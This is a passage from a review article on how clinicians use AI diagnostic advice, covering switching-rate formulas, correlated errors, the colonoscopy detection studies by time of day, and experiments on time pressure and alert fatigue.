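With independent errors, the right-hand side equals the clinician's odds of being right divided by the model's odds. The fresh clinician's odds are 0.92/0.08 = 11.5 and the model's are 0.86/0.14 = 6.1, so the break-even ratio is 1.87. The fresh clinician has to be almost twice as likely to accept right advice as wrong advice, or the model lowers their accuracy. For the overloaded clinician the ratio is 0.65, so the model would improve accuracy even if the clinician settled each disagreement by coin toss.

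Indiscriminate switching always moves the clinician's accuracy towards the model's. If s_r and s_w both equal s, the gain is s × (m − h), where m is the model's accuracy. A design that makes people follow advice more often can therefore raise accuracy without helping them judge the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found this pattern in an experiment with a model that was right 75% of the time. With one interface, participants followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the right advice and overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice. They made more correct decisions overall with the second interface because most of the advice was right.

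### Estimating the switching rates

A hospital can estimate both rates by having clinicians record an answer before and after they see the model's output. Researchers call s_r "relative AI reliance" and 1 − s_w "relative self-reliance" (*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, 2024).

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) reports the necessary counts for 22 endoscopists who looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can become malignant. Across 1,034 pairs of judgments, the endoscopists were right 68.7% of the time alone, and the model was right 85.1% of the time. The endoscopists switched to the model's answer in 86 of the 240 cases where only the model was right (s_r = 0.36) and in 20 of the 70 where only the endoscopist was right (s_w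 = 0.29).

The endoscopists were barely better than indiscriminate in choosing which advice to follow, but the advice still helped because the break-even ratio was only 70/240, or 0.29. The formula predicts a gain of 6.4 points. The actual gain was 5.8 because the endoscopists also changed 16 answers that the model had agreed with, mostly for the worse. Their final accuracy was 74.5%, well below that of the model alone.

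Endoscopists in another experiment were more selective about which advice they followed. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, asked 21 endoscopists to classify 504 bowel lesions from video, with and without a model's diagnosis. Right advice multiplied their odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while wrong advice divided them by 1.85. Their accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2% with the model. When they disagreed with it, they adopted its answer 89% of the time if it seemed very confident and 28% of the time if it seemed very unsure. The software didn't display a confidence score, so they judged the model's confidence by how steadily its label stayed on the screen. Showing the model's uncertainty accurately may therefore be one way to raise s_r without raising s_w.

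Clinicians also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the model. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which doctors read 100 images alone and then again three months later with a model's help. Forty-six correct diagnoses became incorrect, but in 33 of those cases the model's diagnosis had matched the doctor's original one. Counting all 46 as harm from wrong advice would have greatly overstated that harm. Having clinicians read some cases twice without the model would show how often they change their answers anyway.

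### When errors overlap

Independent errors are a convenient assumption, but some images are hard for everyone. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, were already arguing that the reliability of a human-machine pair often depends on differences between its members. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, write the chance that both are wrong as:

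P(both wrong) = e_H × e_M + ρ × √[e_H(1 − e_H) × e_M(1 − e_M)]

Here e_H and e_M are the error rates of the human and the model, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the Barrett's data, both were wrong in 8.1% of cases, compared with the 4.7% expected if their errors were independent. This gives a ρ of about 0.21.

If the correlation between the clinician's errors and the model's is 0.3 in the worked example, the overloaded clinician's gain from selective switching falls from 6.4 points to 5.1, and the fresh clinician's gain disappears. For the fresh clinician, the additional shared errors remove 28 cases per 1,000 from each kind of disagreement. That leaves 41 errors the model could correct and 101 right answers it could spoil, so the break-even ratio rises from 1.87 to 2.48. The correlation may also change with load. A tired clinician who starts to overlook obvious fractures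 makes errors that the model can catch, while one who overlooks only the faintest fractures may miss the same ones as the model.

When doctors and a model make the same errors independently, the overlap can look like over-reliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared doctors who saw a model's suggestions with doctors whose software generated suggestions but hid them. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it made the same error in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%), and doctors who didn't see it made the same error in 19 of 47 (40.4%). The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, the suggestion misled about 28% of the doctors who would otherwise have avoided the error, which is about half the raw rate of 56.9%.

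### When the model is better at every load

If the model is right on 95% of cases, it is more accurate than even a fresh clinician, so choosing who decides based on workload gains nothing. If clinicians switch selectively and their errors are independent of the model's, its advice would raise accuracy to 94.9% for the fresh clinician and 88.7% for the overloaded one. These are large improvements, but both clinicians would still be less accurate than the model alone.

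The clinician can still contribute on individual cases. An overloaded clinician who is right on 80% of cases would be right on 40 of the model's 50 errors per 1,000 if the errors were independent. But it is hard to recognise those 40 among the 230 cases where the two disagree. If the clinician accepted wrong advice 20% of the time in these cases (s_w = 0.2), they would have to accept right advice at least 83% of the time for the pair to match the model's accuracy. Side information can make this possible.

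*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a related limit on combining yes-or-no predictions from people and models whose confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that they are right on 80% of the answers to which they give an 80% chance. If a combining rule is guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate of them, it must essentially always follow the same person or model, except when another is completely certain. Calibration alone therefore isn't enough to divide cases safely, and a hospital also needs data on how the clinician's and the model's answers relate on the same patients.

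The 2026 paper by Guo and colleagues cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which only 30% of human-AI combinations outperformed the better of the two alone. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the same meta-analysis found that combinations were more likely to do so when the human was better than the model. The worked example with the 86% model shows how this can happen. Selective advice improves the overloaded clinician's accuracy far more than the fresh clinician's, but the pair beats its better member by only 0.4 points when the clinician is overloaded, compared with 0.9 when the clinician is fresh.

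### Do weaker readers gain more?

If switching habits stay the same, the formula predicts that less accurate clinicians gain more. With the 86% model and selective switching, each point of lost accuracy adds 0.46 points to the gain. An experiment with 140 radiologists tested whether a similar pattern holds between people. They read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients and gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, with and without seeing a model's probabilities. Of these, 107 read different cases in the two conditions, and 33 read the same 60 cases in both, at least two weeks apart. The researchers measured error as the distance from the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

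The effect of assistance ranged from a 1.3-point increase in error to a 1.4-point reduction. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. When the researchers combined these three predictors, the radiologists with the higher predicted benefit gained 0.07 points and the others gained 0.09. Unaided error, the most direct measure of skill, was not a significant predictor either.

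The link between skill and benefit looked strong when the researchers measured both on the same readings. Each extra point of unaided error appeared to add about a third of a point of benefit, but this was regression to the mean. Suppose two radiologists are equally good, but by luck one scores 75% unaided and the other 85%. If both then score 83% with the model, the first seems to gain 8 points and the second to lose 2. The researchers avoided this problem by measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another.

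In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 58 volunteers judged whether blood was flowing in videos of mouse brains, first unaided and then with a simulated assistant that was right 75% of the time. With the assistant, accuracy rose from 51% to 67% in the weakest group and from 68% to 74% in the middle group, and stayed at 88% in the strongest. Luck in the unaided round probably exaggerates the contrast, because the study used the same unaided scores to form the groups and as their baseline.

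Grouping clinicians by seniority largely avoids this problem, and studies that do so often find that juniors gain more. In the ear-disease experiment, accuracy rose by 11.0 points for professors, 28.8 for senior residents and 32.2 for junior residents. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a review, reports the largest gains among less experienced readers. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found the same in several studies, though many of them had only one reader in a group. But juniors don't always gain the most. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, senior residents gained 4.3 points, junior residents 3.1 and consultants 1.6, which was not significant.

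The size of the gap between clinician and model may explain part of the disagreement. The ear-disease residents started at 54% and 65% accuracy and used a model that was right 95% of the time. The 140 radiologists used a model that performs about as well as a qualified radiologist, so they had less to gain. Weaker readers may also be worse at rejecting bad advice. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment in which 27 radiologists received suggestions that were sometimes deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

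In the 140-radiologist experiment, the model's error did predict the effect of assistance. When the model's probability was within 20 points of the reference, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, their error rose by 16.8 points. These results compare different people, and a tired specialist isn't the same as a novice, so a hospital can't assume that its clinicians will benefit more when they are overloaded. It has to measure s_r and s_w at each level of load.

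### The most accurate model may not be the best teammate

A slightly less accurate model can make the clinician and model more accurate together if its mistakes are easier to spot. For example, a model might be right on 84% of cases instead of 86%, but make errors so odd that the clinician accepts only 5% of them. With s_r still at 0.5 and independent errors, the gain rises from 0.9 to 2.6 points when the clinician is fresh, and from 6.4 to 7.8 points under overload.

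Inkpen's experiment with human users gives some support for this. All three versions of the assistant were 75% accurate, but one made mostly false alarms, one mostly misses, and one an equal number of each. The volunteers were already good at recognising flowing blood, so they could reject a false alarm more easily than notice a miss. In the middle group, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the version that made mostly false alarms, and by about 4 points with each of the others, which was not significant. Only eight people in that group used the false-alarm version, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

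Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out the theory for a user who either accepts the model's recommendation or ignores it and solves the case alone. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs β, and solving the case costs a further λ in time and effort. If the user is right with probability a, accepting is worthwhile when the model's confidence is at least:

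c = a − λ / (1 + β)

The model's accuracy matters only on cases above this threshold, because the user solves the rest without it. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained models to maximise the expected payoff of the user and model together, even if this made the models less accurate on cases the user would solve. Training a simple linear model this way to predict death in hospital from intensive-care records lowered its accuracy from 88.1% to 87.7% but raised the expected payoff from 0.694 to 0.760.

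However, the expected payoff assumes the model's stated confidence is correct. The payoff calculated from actual right and wrong answers fell from 0.800 to 0.765 on the intensive-care records. It also fell on the other three real datasets and rose only on artificial ones. The users were simulated too. The argument that accuracy is the wrong target is sound, but this training method didn't improve decisions on real data.

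The threshold moves point for point with the clinician's accuracy, a. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the values used in most of the experiments, the fresh clinician should accept recommendations at 67% confidence or above, and the overloaded clinician at 55% or above. A developer who assumed the average accuracy of 86% would train the model for a threshold of 61%, which is too low for the fresh clinician and too high for the overloaded one.

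## Whether AI helps more late in the working day: the colonoscopy evidence

If tired clinicians weigh advice as well as fresh ones do, an AI tool should help more at the end of a shift than at the start. Colonoscopy is a good place to check this. The doctor passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and searches the lining while slowly pulling the camera out. Doctors often repeat this for one patient after another all day. Endoscopy units routinely measure the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. Each one-percentage-point rise in ADR is associated with a 3% lower risk of a cancer appearing between scheduled examinations.

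Adenoma detection rate (ADR) is an imperfect measure of accuracy because it counts what doctors find, and the number of adenomas they miss is unknown. If the patients at four o'clock are younger than those at nine, and so have fewer adenomas, ADR will fall even if the doctor searches just as well.

### Two kinds of tool

A doctor can overlook a polyp that is on the screen, or never bring it into view because it sits behind a fold or the camera moved too fast. *Computer-aided detection* (CADe) draws a box around anything in the live video that resembles a polyp. *Computer-aided quality improvement* (CAQ) helps the doctor see more of the bowel by monitoring the speed of withdrawal and warning when the camera has passed a stretch of bowel without showing it. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Colonoscopy* notes that CADe's benefit depends on how much of the lining the doctor exposes,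 which is the reason for combining the two.

CADe is a form of advice, because the doctor decides what to do about each box it draws. CAQ changes how the doctor searches but does not flag polyps. A tired doctor may overlook more and hurry more, so the two tools could perform differently late in the day.

### The Wuhan trials

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Association Between Time*, reanalysed two randomised trials with a total of 1,780 patients at one hospital in Wuhan. The 2019 trial compared CAQ with no tool. The 2020 trial involved a largely different group of doctors and assigned patients to CADe, CAQ, both or neither. Procedures counted as late if they ended in the second part of a half-day, between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. or between 3 and 5 p.m.

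| Group | ADR early | ADR late |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 49 of 357 (13.73%) | 15 of 263 (5.70%) |
| Any AI | 157 of 684 (22.95%) | 105 of 476 (22.06%) |
| CADe alone | 42 of 166 (25.30%) | 15 of 102 (14.71%) |
| CAQ alone | 68 of 349 (19.48%) | 55 of 275 (20.00%) |
| CADe and CAQ | 47 of 169 (27.81%) | 35 of 99 (35.35%) |

Without a tool, ADR more than halved. With any AI it barely moved, so the gain from AI grew from 9.2 points early to 16.4 points late. Lu and colleagues conclude that AI could eliminate the decline. (A summary box at the head of the article gives the direction of the unassisted change the wrong way round, but the tables are clear.)

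Only 15 patients in the late control group had a detected adenoma, a rate of 5.7% with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.5% to 9.2%. Five more would have raised the rate to 7.6%. The steady rate in the AI group is also uncertain. Its early and late rates did not differ significantly, but the counts are compatible with anything from a late fall of almost 6 percentage points to a late rise of 4.

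The CADe-only group's ADR fell by 10.6 points, which Lu and colleagues report as no significant difference (P = .08). The odds of finding an adenoma were 1.97 times as high early as late with CADe and 2.42 times as high with no tool, so the declines were similar. The CADe group was less than half the size of the control group, which helps to explain why only the control group's decline reached significance.

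Whether CADe helped more late in the session depends on how the gain is measured. CADe raised the percentage of patients with an adenoma found by 11.6 points early in the session, from 13.7%, and by 9.0 points late, from 5.7%, so the absolute gain shrank slightly. Lu and colleagues compared odds ratios, which rose from 1.49 early to 2.75 late because the late gain was larger relative to its baseline. The percentage-point gain is more useful to a hospital deciding when to switch the tool on.

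The overall figure stayed steady because of the groups with CAQ. The fairest comparison is within the 2020 trial, where the same doctors used CADe with and without the speed monitor. Late in the session, ADR rose by 7.5 points with both tools and fell by 10.6 points with CADe alone, a difference of 18 points (interval 3 to 33). This is one of many possible comparisons, so it needs repeating, but the withdrawal times are consistent with it. Guidelines recommend withdrawals of at least six minutes. Without a tool, 47% of early withdrawals and 57% of late ones were shorter than that, compared with 19% in both periods with any AI. Hurrying can't be the whole explanation, because unassisted ADR also fell from 17.5% to 7.1% among withdrawals of six minutes or more.

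The result also depends on what counts as late. When the article's hourly detections are regrouped at 1 p.m., unassisted ADR is 12.1% in the morning and 5.0% in the afternoon, and ADR with AI is 24.2% and 16.6%. AI therefore added 12.0 points in the morning and 11.6 in the afternoon, and detection declined in the AI group too. The half-day split is better if lunch restores a doctor's attention, and the 1 p.m. split is better if tiredness builds up all day.

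### Denmark, Riga and three Chinese centres

In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025), four Danish centres alternated between two weeks with CADe and two weeks without, for 795 patients. Before noon, ADR was 46.7% without the tool and 57.7% with it, a gain of 11.0 points. After noon, it was 46.3% without and 61.9% with, a gain of 15.6 points. Unassisted detection fell by only 0.4 points, so offsetting doctors' fatigue can explain little of the extra 4.6-point gain in the afternoon, if that extra gain is real. The alternating weeks also left the groups unbalanced, with 89 patients in the CADe group and 56 in the control group under surveillance after an earlier polyp removal, which may have inflated the gain at both times of day.

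Vilkoite, Tolmanis and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis*, ran a smaller trial in Riga mainly to study time of day. They randomised 400 patients of two experienced endoscopists. CADe raised ADR from 24.0% to 32.0% in the morning and from 17.7% to 28.7% in the afternoon, but neither gain was significant. An assistant made sure that every withdrawal took at least seven minutes, so the doctors could not hurry in the afternoon as the Wuhan doctors apparently did.

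Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring accuracy itself in *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps*. Experts reviewed the video of every examination in a three-centre trial with 1,293 patients, so they could count the polyps that appeared on screen but went unreported. The tool marked polyps and monitored speed.

| Time | Missed without AI | Missed with AI | Reduction |
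|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 a.m. | 30.7% | 20.0% | 10.7 points |
| 10 a.m.–noon | 39.8% | 12.5% | 27.3 points |
| Noon–2 p.m. | 31.8% | 10.6% | 21.2 points |
| 2–4 p.m. | 26.2% | 16.4% | 9.8 points |

Unaided doctors missed the fewest polyps in the last period, and the tool helped least then. Zhang and colleagues describe the hours before noon as the most tiring for endoscopists, which would fit the half-day pattern from Wuhan, but they report no measurement of tiredness. The table supports the conclusion that the tool helped most when unaided doctors missed the most polyps, regardless of the time of day.

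Two other studies touch on this question but can't answer it. Lei, Wang and colleagues, in *Adenoma detection rate is not influenced by the time of day*, found an ADR of 36% in the morning and 35% in the afternoon among 484 patients in Sichuan, all examined with CADe. The study had no unassisted group, so it can't show whether detection would have fallen in the afternoon without CADe. Rao, Walia and colleagues (2026), in *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies at an Australian hospital before and after it acquired CADe, adjusting for time of day. Among diagnostic colonoscopies, the odds ratio for afternoon against morning was 1.10 (interval 0.72 to 1.67), but this doesn't show whether the benefit of CADe differed between morning and afternoon.

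### The Montreal cohort

The strongest evidence in the opposite direction is a conference abstract from Montreal. In *COMPUTER-AIDED COLONOSCOPY ALERT FATIGUE AND ITS EFFECT ON ADENOMA DETECTION*, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,700 routine colonoscopies, 880 of them with CADe, by their position in the doctor's daily list. In the first three procedures, ADR was 10.5 points higher with CADe than without it (49.9% against 39.4%), but in the fourth to seventh it was no higher (39.9% against 40.9%).

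Huang and colleagues attribute this to alert fatigue, in which doctors respond less to the boxes after seeing many of them. However, nobody randomised these procedures, and only doctors with long lists have a fourth to seventh procedure, so the early and late groups may differ in their doctors as well as their patients. The gap between early and late procedures is also milder when measured by adenomas per colonoscopy than by ADR. CADe added 0.27 adenomas per colonoscopy early (interval 0.14 to 0.41) and 0.11 late (−0.09 to 0.31), and the intervals overlap.

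A study that claims AI helps more or less late in the day has to compare the late gain with the early gain. It is not enough for one gain to be significant and the other not. The next table compares the two gains using the published figures, without adjusting for differences between patients. A positive number in the last column means that the tool helped more late in the day than early.

| Study and tool | Early gain | Late gain | Change in gain (95% interval) |
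|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, any AI | 9.2 | 16.4 | +7.1 (0.5 to 13.8) |
| Lu and colleagues, any AI, split at 1 p.m. | 12.0 | 11.6 | −0.4 (−7.5 to 6.6) |
| Lu and colleagues, CADe alone | 11.6 | 9.0 | −2.6 (−13.1 to 8.0) |
| Lagström and colleagues, CADe | 11.0 | 15.6 | +4.6 (−9.8 to 19.0) |
| Vilkoite and colleagues, CADe | 8.0 | 11.1 | +3.1 (−13.9 to 20.1) |
| Huang and colleagues, CADe | 10.5 | −1.0 | −11.5 (−23.6 to 0.6) |

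Only the first row's interval excludes zero. That row combines CADe with CAQ, and when the same procedures are split at 1 p.m., the gain is almost the same before and after. In a precision-weighted average of the four CADe comparisons, the late gain is about 3 points smaller than the early one, with an interval from 9 points smaller to 4 points larger. The average is rough because the studies define "late" differently, but it gives no reason to expect CADe to help more at the end of the day.

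### Why the results differ

The changes in gain differ by almost 19 points between Montreal and the overall Wuhan result, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Montreal and Wuhan's CADe-only group differ by 9 points, which chance could easily explain. The type of tool therefore accounts for much of the apparent contradiction. A speed monitor may preserve the quality of the search late in a session, while a detection tool can only mark what a hurried doctor brings into view. This explanation is plausible and the 2020 Wuhan trial supports it, but no other trial has compared the two tools by time of day.

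Unassisted ADR also affects how much AI can help. In Wuhan it was 5.7% late in the day, which left much room for improvement, whereas in Montreal and Denmark it was 39% or more all day. Some of that difference comes from the patients. The Danish patients averaged 64 years old and many had a positive stool test, while those in Wuhan averaged about 49. A steady unassisted ADR explains why a tool might bring no extra benefit late in the day, but not why CADe's benefit in Montreal would vanish.

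Alert fatigue could reduce the benefit of CADe later in the day, and CADe certainly produces enough false alarms to cause it. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the software marked something in all 511 patients who had no polyps. The review *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy* cites a study with an average of 27.3 false alerts per colonoscopy, most of them set off by the bowel wall. At that rate, a doctor would see about 190 over seven procedures. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, with about 3,000 patients, found that only the system with the lower false-positive rate (0.6%) significantly improved ADR. So false alarms probably reduce the benefit of CADe. It is unclear whether they reduce it more as the day goes on, because neither of these sources followed doctors through a list, and the Montreal abstract doesn't report how many boxes doctors ignored. The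 afternoon gains in Denmark and Riga are evidence against a general effect, though both are imprecise. Doctors accept fewer repeated alerts in electronic health records, but those alerts are a different kind of interruption.

The Danish and Wuhan studies don't reliably show whether the benefit of AI late in the day depends on the doctor's experience. The Danish gains were similar for experts (12.6 points) and non-experts (11.3), but Lagström and colleagues did not also split them by time of day. Lu and colleagues did, but their labels conflict. One table lists 812 procedures for the most experienced doctors and 184 for the least experienced, and the others reverse these numbers. The Wuhan results by experience are unusable until somebody corrects this.

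Case mix remains a possible explanation in every study. In Wuhan, 64% of early patients came for screening, compared with 56% of late ones, and the late patients were slightly younger. Randomisation makes patients with and without AI comparable at a given hour, but it doesn't make early patients comparable with late ones.

### Night shifts in radiology

Imaging has even less evidence of this kind. Albano, Vignati and colleagues (2026), in *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs*, studied a Milan hospital where orthopaedic surgeons read X-rays at night without a radiologist. After the hospital introduced fracture-detection software, the share of patients recalled because a radiologist disagreed with the surgeon's reading the next morning went from 0.22% to 0.18%, not a significant change (P = 0.42). The radiologists could see the software's marks during their review, and the study has no daytime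 comparison.

Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* that trainees on night shifts in Poitiers found 85.7% of brain haemorrhages alone, and 95.2% when their answers were combined with the software's. The researchers combined the answers afterwards, so the trainees never saw the software's output at night. The gain amounts to two of 21 haemorrhages. The combined specificity of 99.3% also assumes that the trainees would have dismissed all of the software's additional false alarms while accepting its correct alerts for those two haemorrhages.

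The software's accuracy may also vary. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports a relative decline in the model's performance during night shifts. Fatigue can't explain this, so a likely reason is that different patients arrive at night. But in Poitiers the software's sensitivity was about the same at night (90.5%) as overall (88.8%). A hospital that measures its clinicians' accuracy by time of day should also measure the model's.

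### A trial that would decide the question

The missing study would randomise patients to an early or late appointment and, separately, to a tool or no tool, with the same doctors in every group. Separate groups for CADe, CAQ and both would show which kind of tool helps late in the day. The software would log every alert box and whether the doctor paused to look, and experts would review the videos, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. This would distinguish a doctor who ignores alerts from one who withdraws too fast for the software to detect anything.

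With ADR between 40% and 50%, such a trial comparing a single tool with none would need about 6,000 colonoscopies for an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point change in gain. Average gains in routine practice may be smaller than in the trials. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans Health Administration facilities, some of which were randomly selected to receive CADe. ADR rose by 4 points at those facilities and fell slightly at the others, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's news report *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Splitting the study's results by the hour and by position in the doctor's list would leave differences in case mix, but it would probably show whether CADe's benefit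 changes by more than a few points during the day.

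## How load changes the way people use AI advice

The colonoscopy studies don't show whether doctors responded less to the alert boxes as the day went on. Experiments that record responses, many of them with volunteers rather than clinicians, have found that pressure can make people either more or less likely to follow advice. Either change alters the switching rates, and therefore how much a model helps under heavy load.

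Most of the results fit the simple explanation that people in a hurry do whatever takes the least time. Accepting the model's answer is quickest when it is already on the screen, but carrying on without it is quickest when they have already given their own answer or when the advice is a pop-up that blocks the patient's record. No study has tested this explanation directly, and staff sometimes have better reasons to overrule a model when they are busy.

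### Pathologists against the clock

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathologists, residents and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because some DNA tests are unreliable when too little of the sample is tumour. The participants first worked alone and then, two weeks later, saw a model's estimate with each image. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

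The researchers measured reliance by how far each estimate had moved:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − model|)

A pathologist who first estimated 20%, saw the model's 40% and settled on 30% scores 0.5 on the index, and one who adopted the 40% scores 1. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a significant difference. However, the index counts movement in any direction, so a pathologist who went from 20% down to 10%, away from the model's estimate, would still get a positive score. Hurried estimates may vary more from one occasion to the next, so some of the increase could be random variation.

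The model reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The model seemed to help more under time pressure, but the interaction was far from significant (P = 0.46).

One common DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate met that threshold. Wrong advice overturned a right answer equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. Time pressure did seem to make these mistakes larger, as the average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, the 8.4-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way.

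The model was also inaccurate on about half the images. Over the whole experiment, participants switched to the model's side of the 25% line 67 times. Of these switches, 38 made a right answer wrong and 29 corrected a wrong one. Participants' average error still fell, so a laboratory that monitored only that measure would not notice that more right answers were lost than gained.

In a second analysis of the experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that participants relied more on the model when its estimate was close to their own mistaken first estimate. The researchers expected the countdown to strengthen this tendency, but it seemed to weaken it. Ten seconds may have been too short to form a firm opinion, so participants relied on the model whether or not it agreed with them.

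### Seeing the advice first or answering first

Under time pressure, it makes a large difference whether people see the AI's advice before or after they give their own answer. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 online volunteers treat fictional aliens for 20 minutes. Each patient was a logic puzzle with a list of symptoms and rules for choosing a medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some volunteers saw the recommendation with the puzzle, and others had to answer before they saw it. Half of the volunteers worked with a timer that suggested 60 seconds per patient.

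In the table, over-reliance is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that the volunteer's answer matched. Volunteers earned half a point towards accuracy for choosing an inferior medicine.

| Arrangement | Timer | Accuracy | Seconds per case | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| No advice | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice first | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
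| Own answer first | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

When the advice was shown first, the timer significantly increased over-reliance, from 41% to 59%. Yet these volunteers lost only 3 points of accuracy, while those without advice lost 15. The benefit of seeing advice first therefore grew from 11 points to 23, but this 12-point increase is uncertain by about 14 points either way. An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues found no such increase. Its 159 volunteers alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and the benefit was 16 points without the timer and 13 with it.

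In the earlier experiment, volunteers who had worked a timed block stayed fast after the timer was removed. If clinicians do the same, a busy morning could affect how carefully they check the model's advice during a quiet afternoon.

When people answer before seeing the AI's advice, their reliance on it also depends on which step they have to rush. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues that shortened each step separately. Less time to study the case before the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance. Less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced it, presumably because keeping an answer is quicker than changing it.

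### Following more advice without judging it better

In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider studied the effect of a queue. Participants in a laboratory made recommendations to a stream of customers with a good algorithm, a poor one or none. They were more willing to follow the algorithm when customers arrived quickly, but this did not always save time because they spent time deciding whether to follow it. Participants with an algorithm served customers faster than those without one only when the load was high and the algorithm was good, although working faster would have benefited them in every condition. The group with a high load and a good algorithm became especially quick in later rounds, as they increasingly accepted the advice by default. Accepting advice by default works well while the algorithm is good, but nobody is checking the advice when the algorithm fails.

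Ideally, busy people would become more selective about the advice they accept, and some evidence suggests they can. A draft study of child-welfare screening cites a 2022 laboratory experiment by Snyder and colleagues in which people under high load got better at telling a good algorithm from a poor one. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* found the opposite with 302 online workers who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. When the advice came with a written explanation from a language model, a 30-second limit made them accept less of the right advice and resist less of the wrong advice. They spent about 20 seconds on each review with the limit, compared with about 30 without it.

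The hotel task gave people little basis for judging the advice, far less than a radiologist has. Half of the advice was wrong, the workers got no feedback after two practice reviews, and people are right only about 55% of the time on this task without help. Still, the result shows that load can worsen both switching rates at once, so a hospital can't assume that a clinician who follows more advice is getting more of its benefit.

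### Alerts that clinicians stop answering

Clinicians often override advice that interrupts them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts in electronic health records. People usually blame alert fatigue, a term that covers two mechanisms with different remedies. One is overload, in which the clinician has too much information and too little time to pick out the useful alerts. The other is desensitisation, in which the clinician gets used to an alert and stops noticing it, even when there are few others.

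Ancker and colleagues tested the two explanations on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Overload would lead clinicians with more patients, more complex patients, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts to accept fewer alerts, while desensitisation would cause acceptance of a new alert to start high and then decline.

The data partly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no difference. Only one of six new reminders, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a decline, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

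Ancker and colleagues counted visits per year, so they compared clinicians who worked more with clinicians who worked less and did not measure time pressure. The lack of a link with patient numbers is therefore weak evidence about what happens on a busy afternoon. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of the reminders, which doesn't fit the overload explanation. Six reminders are also too few to rule out desensitisation. In another study they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

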